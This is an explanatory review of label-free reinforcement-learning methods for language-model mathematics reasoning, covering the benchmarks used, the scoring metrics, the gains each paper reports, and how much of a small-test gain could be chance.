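# Benchmark evidence for label-free reasoning training: how gains on mathematics tests are measured and how far they can be trusted

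## Label-free training, the mathematics tests and the scores

Label-free reasoning training teaches a language model to solve problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, without using the correct answers. The model produces several solutions to each problem, and a number computed from those solutions or from the model's probabilities replaces the answer key. The evidence that this works is mostly higher scores on a few mathematics tests, some with only 30 problems.

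Label-free training is meant to get around the limited supply of answer keys. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that human-made answers cost too much at the scale training now needs, and that reliable ones will become hard to get at all in fields where models match or overtake the experts.

### Learning from sampled answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore produce eight different solutions when given the same problem eight times. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. A training program samples a group of solutions to one problem, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward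 solutions more probable and low-reward ones less probable. It then repeats the process on other problems with the adjusted model.

A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others in its group. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) gives the central quantity, the advantage of a solution, as

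advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in a solution, and a negative one lowers it. If all the solutions in a group have the same reward, the problem contributes no learning signal.

Gold-label training gives a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Label-free training can keep the rest of the method and change only the source of the reward.

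The majority-vote reward comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). A program extracts the final answer from each sampled solution, finds the most common answer, and gives a reward of 1 to each solution with that answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose eight solutions to a problem end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7 and 30. The five that end in 12 get 1 and the other three get 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.625) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.484) gives each of the five an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the three about −1.29.

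This calculation doesn't depend on whether 12 is right. If it is, the rewards are the same as in gold-label training. If the right answer is 7, gold-label training would have reinforced the two solutions with that answer, whereas the majority-vote reward makes them less likely.

Zuo and colleagues train on the test problems themselves, with the answers withheld, and then measure the score on those same problems. This is what "test-time" in the name refers to. Studying this is legitimate, since a model in use could also practise on the questions it is given. But training and test problems are usually separate, and this difference matters when interpreting the scores.

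A confidence reward needs no vote. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, and the solution has T tokens, then

H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

reward = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ)

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a step at which all four are equally likely has an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), which lowers the reward. A step at which one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.17. The reward is highest for solutions in which nearly all the probability fell on one token at every step. The method does not need a program to extract and match final answers, so it also applies to long free-form text, which Prabhudesai and colleagues count as an advantage over voting.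 Other versions, which He and colleagues list, base the reward on the distance from a uniform distribution, the probability of the whole solution, or the gap between the two most likely tokens.

Both kinds of reward depend on the assumption that answers on which a model's attempts agree, or in which it is confident in this purely numerical sense, are more often right than its other answers. Researchers use the tests below to check this assumption.

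### The tests

| Test | Year | Level | Answer format | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | Grade school | Number | 1,319 in the test set |
| MATH-500 | 2023, from problems published in 2021 | High-school competition | Number or expression | 500 |
| AMC | Exams of 2022 and 2023, or of 2023 only | High-school competition | Integer in the 83-problem version; multiple choice in the original exam | 83 or 40 |
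| AIME | New exams every year | High-school competition, by qualification | Integer from 0 to 999 | 30 a year |
| Minerva | 2022 | Undergraduate science and mathematics | Number or symbolic answer | 272 |
| OlympiadBench | 2024 | Olympiads and Chinese college entrance exam | Number, expression, equation, interval or tuple | 674 in a common subset; 8,476 in full |

GSM8K is the only grade-school test here. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write about 8,500 word problems, most of them for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

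*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school contests, sorted into five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The researchers also gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing. This subset, known as MATH-500, should be about as hard as the full test set.

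AMC and AIME are successive rounds of the same American contest. The AMC 12, a multiple-choice exam for students up to grade 12, is used as a benchmark in two versions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AIMO Validation AMC* describes 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 exams, reworded so that each has an integer answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses 40 problems from 2023 alone. Both versions are called AMC, so two papers' AMC scores are comparable only if the papers used the same number of problems.

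Students who do well on the AMC go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), organised by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Each exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and the MAA describes the questions as much harder than the AMC's. There are two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, which benchmark users combine. For example, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, counts the exams of 6 and 12 February 2025 as one set of 30 questions.

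The Minerva test is named after a Google model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) gathered the test's 272 problems from MIT's open course materials for *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. The courses include solid-state chemistry and special relativity, so a "mathematics average" that includes Minerva partly measures science.

*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, more than half of them with images. Work on text-only models often uses a much smaller part, which *Figure It Out* (2025) describes as 674 English mathematics problems without images, about 8% of the original.

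On all of these tests a program compares the model's final answer with the reference answer, usually with some allowance for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. The reasoning is not scored, as Lewkowycz and colleagues state for their own evaluation, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number by a flawed route. How much one problem affects a score depends on the number of problems in the test. Solving one more problem on every attempt raises a score on AIME by 3.3 percentage points and a score on GSM8K by less than a tenth of a point.

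### Five ways to score the same model

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Researchers estimate it by sampling k answers per problem, taking the share that is correct, and averaging over problems. This estimate is called avg@k. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* reports avg@32 on AIME and AMC because those tests are small, and Pass@1 on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

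Greedy accuracy is the share of problems a model answers correctly when it always takes the most probable next token, which removes the randomness and yields one fixed answer per problem. It takes little compute, but it can differ considerably from Pass@1. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, scored 16.67% on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding and 10.00% with random sampling averaged over eight runs. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures by name. Zuo and colleagues, for example, use "pass@1" for an average over 16 samples in their main results and for greedy accuracy in some additional ones.

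To compute maj@k, a program checks only the most frequent of k answers to each problem. This usually scores higher than checking a single answer because, as Lewkowycz and colleagues explain, there are many more ways to be wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Their largest model scored 33.6% on MATH with one greedy answer and 50.3% with a vote among 64. Voting lowers accuracy on problems where the wrong answers coincide.

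The most generous score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual way of estimating it. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong, so the formula gives the chance that at least one is right. For k = 1 it reduces to c/n. If fewer than k samples are wrong, the estimate is 1. The score for the test is the mean over its problems.

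Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is biased. With one correct sample out of eight and k = 4, it gives 0.41, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.50.

A user could achieve the pass@k score only if someone could recognise the right answer among the k attempts. The score also depends heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100.

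A made-up test with three problems shows how these scores can diverge. A model answers each problem eight times before some label-free training and eight times after it.

| Problem | Correct out of 8, before | Correct out of 8, after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Before training, the three wrong answers to A all differ, the five wrong answers to B split into groups of two, two and one, and four of the seven wrong answers to C are identical. The vote therefore gets A and B right and C wrong. Suppose also that greedy decoding solves only A before training and both A and B afterwards.

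For pass@4 before training, A scores 1 because only three samples are wrong, so any four include a right one. B scores 1 − C(5,4)/C(8,4) = 1 − 5/70 = 0.93, and C scores 1 − C(7,4)/C(8,4) = 1 − 35/70 = 0.50. The mean is 81.0%. After training, the three values are 1, 1 and 0.

| Score | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
| avg@8, the estimate of Pass@1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | +25.0 |
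| maj@8 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| pass@4 | 81.0% | 66.7% | −14.3 |

The answer to B that used to win the vote narrowly now appears almost every time, so a single sample is nearly as good as the old vote. The vote itself has not improved, and the model no longer occasionally solves C. This training would show a large improvement in a paper that reported only pass@1, but damage in one that reported only pass@4.

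Real models also behave this way. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same worked solutions, its accuracy with one guess kept rising more or less steadily, while its accuracy with 100 guesses fell sharply after the first few passes. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which made the samples too alike to cover the possible solutions. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller effect without any training, using a sampling method that favours outputs to which the base model already gives high probability. On MATH-500, the method raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while pass@8 fell from 81.6% to 80.0%.

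### Points, percentages and starting models

A gain can also be expressed either in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting score. In the toy example, avg@8 rises from 37.5% to 62.5%, a gain of 25 points, or 67% in relative terms. The two can give very different impressions when the starting score is low. A model that goes from solving one AIME problem to solving two has gained 3.3 points, or 100%. *TTRL* reports in its abstract a relative gain of about 211% on AIME 2024 for a rise from 12.9 to 40.2, which is 27.3 points. Both figures are correct, but the relative one depends as much on the 12.9 as on the 40.2, and so on how well the starting model happened to do on that test.

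That in turn depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a problem, it may solve it, or it may continue with something else that could plausibly appear on a web page. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer in the format a user requests. The difference matters because the grading program has to find the answer. On MATH-500, it looks inside a box command in the typesetting language LaTeX, so a model that writes the right number somewhere else can lose the mark. Zhang and colleagues found that 12.2% of base models' responses to AIME problems under ordinary sampling had no final answer.

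The same base model can get very different scores on the same test. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues report 71.1%, while *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* reports 49.4%. Both used a temperature of 0.6, but Zhang and colleagues allowed responses about twice as long. This and differences in the prompt may each explain part of the gap, which, at about 22 points, is larger than many of the gains reported in this field.

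The strongest systems have had little room to improve on the older tests for some time. In early 2024, He and colleagues gave that as a reason for building OlympiadBench, citing 97.0% on GSM8K and 84.3% on MATH for OpenAI's GPT-4 with special prompting. Small open models have much more room to improve, so training can show an effect. In the 2026 comparison just mentioned, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 4.8% on that year's AIME, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter instruct model from Meta, started at 26.4% on MATH-500. Researchers can also download these models, change their parameters and repeat a run on modest hardware; Zuo and colleagues did all their experiments on eight graphics processors. The tests also come with answer keys, which researchers need to check whether label-free training worked, even though the training itself doesn't use them.

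## Gains reported by the authors of the methods

The first evidence for each label-free method came from its inventors, who scored a model on mathematics tests, trained it without answers, and scored it again. Three papers from the spring of 2025 established this procedure. Zuo and colleagues tested the majority-vote reward in a method called TTRL, and Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the low-entropy reward in a method called RENT. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested Intuitor, which uses another confidence reward. All three papers report gains on several families of models. But TTRL and most of the RENT experiments train on the same questions used for scoring, while Intuitor trains on separate ones, so the gains mean different things.

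### Scores on the questions used for training

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each test. For AIME 2024, they trained on the exam's own 30 questions, without the answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, a vote among them determined the provisional answer, and the GRPO update used 32 of the solutions. Training ran for 80 rounds on AIME, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. If a round is one pass through the questions, the model attempted each AIME question 5,120 times. Zuo and colleagues then estimated Pass@1 on the same questions from 16 new solutions to each, at a temperature of 0.6 and with at most 3,072 tokens per solution.

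They also included GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
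| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
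| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 | – |

The second row shows the best-known result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, gained the equivalent of eight AIME problems. It got slightly worse on GPQA, although it had trained on those questions too. Voting gives a weaker signal on GPQA because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so wrong solutions coincide far more often than on AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999.

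The gains outside the Qwen family are smaller. Ministral-8B-Instruct gained 5.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 36.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell on AIME from four correct solutions out of 480 before training to none after it. Zuo and colleagues write that AIME scores at least doubled for all six models in their main comparison, but they report a relative gain of only 73.6% for Qwen3-8B.

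The measured gain also depends on how answers are decoded. With one greedy answer per question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after training (the starting score came from another paper), but its sampled score doubled. On MATH-500, the greedy score rose from 33.0% to 80.0%.

Voting can help on an exam even when most votes are wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were the same as gold labels would have produced. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong solution correctly receives 0 because it differs from a voted answer that is also wrong. Lucky hits were common here because this model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

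The 92% reward accuracy makes the method look better than it is, though, because whenever the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong solution. For example, if 5 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 26 are wrong in various ways, the 26 correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 81%. But training makes only the five that share the wrong answer more probable, and it makes the right one less probable.

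RENT has a similar design. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions for MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA, and used separate training problems only for GSM8K. During training they sampled 5 solutions per question. To score the models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, with 5 solutions per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, 10 on GPQA, 32 on AMC and 64 on AIME. All six models are instruct models.

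| Instruct model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 → 49.2 | 14.7 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 6.8 | 0.2 → 3.3 | 17.9 → 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7 → 85.9 | 49.6 → 54.8 | 22.1 → 33.9 | 6.1 → 8.2 | 20.6 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.5 → 74.8 | 54.8 → 59.7 | 25.1 → 29.8 | 2.6 → 7.2 | 24.7 → 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.2 → 86.3 | 74.4 → 81.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 9.2 → 14.5 | 24.4 → 28.5 |
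| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 → 91.1 | 76.2 → 82.3 | 42.3 → 51.8 | 11.0 → 27.0 | 31.1 → 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.6 → 96.7 | 83.4 → 88.2 | 49.5 → 59.1 | 14.3 → 16.7 | 22.5 → 40.0 |

All thirty scores rose, most of them modestly. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B gained the equivalent of nearly five problems, while the mathematics version of the same size gained less than one. The MATH-500 gains were between 2 and 7 points, far below those of TTRL on Qwen base models. One reason is the higher starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct began at 83.4% on MATH-500, the same score that the base version of that model reached after TTRL. Label-free training had therefore improved the base model about as much on this test as its manufacturer's ordinary further training had, and much more on AIME 2024.

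### What practice on the test can show

A model may score higher on practised questions because it has become better at mathematics, or because it has become more consistent on those particular questions. In the earlier three-problem example, an answer that had narrowly won the vote came to appear almost every time. Consistency can increase this way without any effect on other questions, even when the answer key is withheld.

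The score after training is still the right measure for someone who only wants the best answers to a fixed batch of questions. It does not estimate how the trained model would do on next year's AIME, because the model hasn't been trained on that test.

Zuo and colleagues report two results suggesting that training does more than make a model's answers consistent. If training only made the model settle on the answer that already won each question's vote, Pass@1 after training could not exceed maj@k before training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, however, avg@16 after training is more than 20 points above maj@16 before training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, avg@64 after training exceeds the earlier maj@64 on every test they tried. Some votes must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training.

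That rules out the simplest form of the objection, but the gain may not come from better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had scored lower on these problems than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. Rambling until the length limit lowers both single-answer and majority-vote accuracy, so a model that learns to finish its responses improves on both measures.

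Zuo and colleagues' other reason is a transfer test, in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and scored it on the others with greedy decoding. Scores rose substantially on all of them, and they conclude that TTRL does not depend on overfitting, meaning improvement confined to the training questions.

Training on AMC and testing on MATH-500 is the right kind of test, and the result is good evidence that some of the gain carries over to questions the model has not practised. However, the test covers only one model, which started with a lot of room to improve how it presents its answers. Learning to stop and to put the answer in the expected place would also carry over from AMC to MATH-500, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from better reasoning. The test also does not measure how much of the 27.3-point gain on AIME 2024 would remain on an AIME that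 the model had not seen in training.

### Scores on separate problems

Intuitor avoids the difficulty by training on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and testing on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. With T tokens in the solution and N tokens in the vocabulary,

self-certainty = −(1/(T·N)) · Σₜ Σᵥ log(N · pₜ(v))

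Self-certainty is 0 for a vocabulary of four equally likely tokens. If one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 2.08. If the three unlikely tokens drop to 0.001 each, self-certainty rises to 3.80, while entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.02. Self-certainty therefore still rewards concentration when entropy is already close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues sampled seven solutions per problem for the two smallest models and made about one pass through the training problems. They tested with greedy decoding, so each score is based on one answer per problem. They also ran gold-label training on the same problems.

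| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K, self-certainty | GSM8K, gold-label | MATH-500 before | MATH-500, self-certainty | MATH-500, gold-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.4 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
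| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

The rise from 0.2% to 71.1% is the largest in any of these papers, but it is among the least informative about mathematics. A score of 0.2% means about three correct answers to 1,319 grade-school problems. Zhao and colleagues explain that this base model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and they discuss its improvement as learning to follow instructions. The larger models also have odd starting scores, with Qwen2.5-7B beginning 12 points below Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues report that before training, the 7B model would solve the problem it was given and then go on to an unrelated one.

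Llama and OLMo, the two models that had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and 4 to 7 on MATH-500. Their gains are probably a better guide to what the method adds once a model answers in the proper form. The gains still came on problems outside the training set, and training with gold labels did little better.

Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward, raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 11.9 points on GSM8K and 6.8 on MATH-500, compared with 15.3 and 9.2 for training with gold labels. Majority-vote training on the same problems came closer to the gold-label results, scoring 82.0% and 63.6%. Small changes in set-up can move scores by about as much as the gap between these two label-free methods. For example, sampling 14 solutions per problem instead of 7 raised Intuitor's scores to 81.4% and 64.4%.

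Zhao and colleagues also describe failures. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B stayed near zero. With a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, three times as high, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then deteriorated.

RENT's only evidence on problems separate from its training problems is its GSM8K column, which Prabhudesai and colleagues cite to show that the method does not merely overfit. The result is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 90.6% to 91.1%, but with fewer than ten points left to gain, a small rise is to be expected and is little evidence for or against overfitting.

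But a high starting score can't explain the whole column. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 25 points left to gain on GSM8K and gained 0.3. On MATH-500, where the models practised on the test questions, two models with similar starting scores, 74.4% and 76.2%, gained 6.6 and 6.1 points. That practice is one obvious possible explanation for the difference. Another is that the tests themselves differ, since a confidence reward has nothing to correct if a model makes its remaining mistakes confidently every time.

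Mistral-7B-Instruct is the exception. It rose from 38.1% to 49.2% on GSM8K problems it had not trained on, solving about 146 more, while a run that rewarded only the answer format reached 39.3%. A confidence reward can therefore improve performance on new problems of the same kind, though it clearly did so for only one of six models. The same model gained only 2.1 points on MATH-500 even though it had trained on those questions, so practising on a test doesn't guarantee a large gain.

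In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) later ran the majority-vote reward as a baseline for their own method, using the MATH training problems. Two of their models also appear in the TTRL paper, so the results can be roughly compared.

| Model and test | Trained on the test questions, Zuo and colleagues | Trained on MATH training problems, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 6.0 → 13.3 | 6.9 → 8.3 |
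| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 19.4 → 31.3 | 17.5 → 21.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.9 → 61.6 | 44.4 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 7.9 → 23.3 | 4.4 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 34.8 → 56.6 | 22.4 → 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 49.2 → 71.0 |

For Llama, the gains on unpractised questions are between a fifth and about a third of those on practised ones. For Qwen, they are under half as large on AIME, three quarters as large on AMC, and slightly larger on MATH-500. The two teams used different prompts, learning rates and numbers of solutions per vote (64 versus 8), so the table can't isolate the effect of practice. It suggests that the effect is large for some models and tests and absent for others, and that a TTRL score doesn't reliably predict performance on new questions.

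### Tests and reporting in 2026

JURY-RL improves on earlier practice by keeping the vote and adding a check. After the vote proposes an answer, software translates the problem and the answer into a formal language and tries to prove the answer correct in the proof checker Lean. If a proof succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, as in TTRL.

If no proof is found, a fallback reward applies. In the earlier example, five of the eight solutions end in 12, two in 7 and one in 30. With the paper's settings, each solution ending in 12 gets about −0.002, each ending in 7 gets +0.108, and the one ending in 30 gets −0.204. The unproved majority answer therefore gets almost no reward, while the next most common answer gets a positive one. The reward no longer comes from the model's outputs alone, but the training still needs no answer key.

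Chen and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training problems and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They sampled 16 solutions per question on AIME, 8 on AMC, and 4 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and they report a 95% confidence interval with every score. After training with JURY-RL, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 4.4% to 13.8% (±1.8 points) on AIME 2024, from 1.7% to 7.5% (±1.6) on AIME 2025, and from 49.2% to 75.7% (±0.7) on MATH-500.

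The intervals are useful for judging the weaker results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 44.4% ± 2.1 to 48.8% ± 2.6 on MATH-500, and the two ranges overlap. An interval as narrow as ±1.8 on 30 questions evidently reflects the variation between repeated answers to the same questions, and doesn't include how the result might change with a different set of 30.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep the older design of training on the test questions. Their method, TTRL-Guard, adds three safeguards to the majority vote. It reduces the reward for a question while its voted answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and sometimes skips questions on which a once-contested answer has become dominant. They estimate Pass@1 from only four solutions per question and report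 no error bars in their main comparison.

The abstract reports a relative improvement of 54% over TTRL on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1%, against 15.6% with TTRL. The difference is between two and three of the 30 problems, or about ten more correct solutions with four attempts at each problem. Lin and colleagues also ran plain TTRL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reached 52.1% on MATH-500, lower than the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues had reported. This narrows the apparent advantage of practising on the test questions for that model.

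Their new contribution is to track results on individual problems. Pooling three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, they find that the models learned through TTRL to solve 0.7% of problems that they could not solve before, while accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems that were initially solvable. Most of the rise in average scores came from problems that the models could already solve some of the time. The damage varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

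Such losses are worth reporting because an average score hides them, but the Llama figures are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report an average loss of 63 percentage points on the problems that got worse. Those problems made up 53.8% of the test, so the loss would lower the overall score by about 34 points, and no other sizeable group of problems improved on average. Yet they also report that Pass@1 for the same model and test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same model tested in the same way. The general pattern may well hold, but its size is uncertain.

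Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions instead of mathematics. The reward is the log-probability that a second, frozen language model assigns to each token of a response. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each trained model's responses to 805 separate prompts against its responses from before training. The score is a win rate in which a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no change. The win rate was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 55.0% for Llama-3.2-1B.

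Gorbett and Shirazi also replaced the second model with one whose parameters were random. Qwen2.5-0.5B still had a win rate of 55.8% after this training, against 70.0% with the best real model in that comparison. More than a quarter of the margin over 50% therefore appeared without any useful information in the reward. A win rate also doesn't measure correctness. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but then calls it the country's largest city and places it on the northern coast.

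The six papers differ in what they tested and in what they left open.

| Method | Training questions | What the authors varied | What they left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | The test questions | Model, test, training algorithm, decoding | Practice on the scored questions, except in one transfer test; variation between training runs |
| RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues | The test questions; separate ones for GSM8K | Model, test, type of reward | Practice on the scored questions in four of five tests; variation between training runs |
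| Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues | MATH training problems | Model, type of reward, solutions per problem | Base models' trouble with chat prompts; sampling variation, with one greedy answer per problem |
| JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues | MATH training problems | Model, type of reward, fallback when no proof succeeds | The choice of 30 questions in each AIME set |
| TTRL-Guard, Lin and colleagues | The test questions | Model, test, each safeguard separately | Practice on the scored questions; sampling variation, with four answers per question |
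| Cross-model entropy, Gorbett and Shirazi | 5,000 general instructions | Model being trained, model that supplies the reward | Correctness of the responses; agreement with human judges |

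## How much of a gain on one small test can be chance

The gains in these papers range from a fraction of a percentage point to about 70 points, and most come without any estimate of error. A gain can depend by chance on which problems are on the test, which answers the model samples, and how the training run goes. A short formula can estimate the variation from the first two sources, but measuring the variation between training runs requires repeating the training.

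### The error in a single score

Suppose a test has n problems and the model answers each of them K times. Let pᵢ be the probability that a single answer to problem i is correct. The observed share of correct answers to that problem differs from pᵢ by a chance error with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, as with K tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ. The problems also differ in difficulty, so pᵢ itself varies, with variance Var(pᵢ). If the problems are independent draws from a large pool, the two variances add, and averaging over n problems divides the sum by n:

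Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nK)

E is the average over the pool. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. With enough problems, a score falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. Miller (2024) gives this decomposition in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to applying ordinary experimental statistics to language-model tests.

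A model that averages 30% on AIME has a total variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 per answer. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from differences between problems and 0.09 from randomness within each problem. With one answer to each of the 30 problems, the variance of the score is 0.21/30 = 0.007, and the standard error is 8.4 points. With 16 answers per problem, the variance is (0.12 + 0.09/16)/30 = 0.0042, and the standard error is 6.5 points. More answers per problem cannot reduce the standard error below √(0.12/30), or 6.3 points.

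More answers to the same problems therefore can't replace more problems. One answer to each of 60 problems gives a standard error of 5.9 points, lower than that from an unlimited number of answers to each of 30 problems. The next table gives standard errors in percentage points. It uses the same two variances for every test, so only the number of problems differs.
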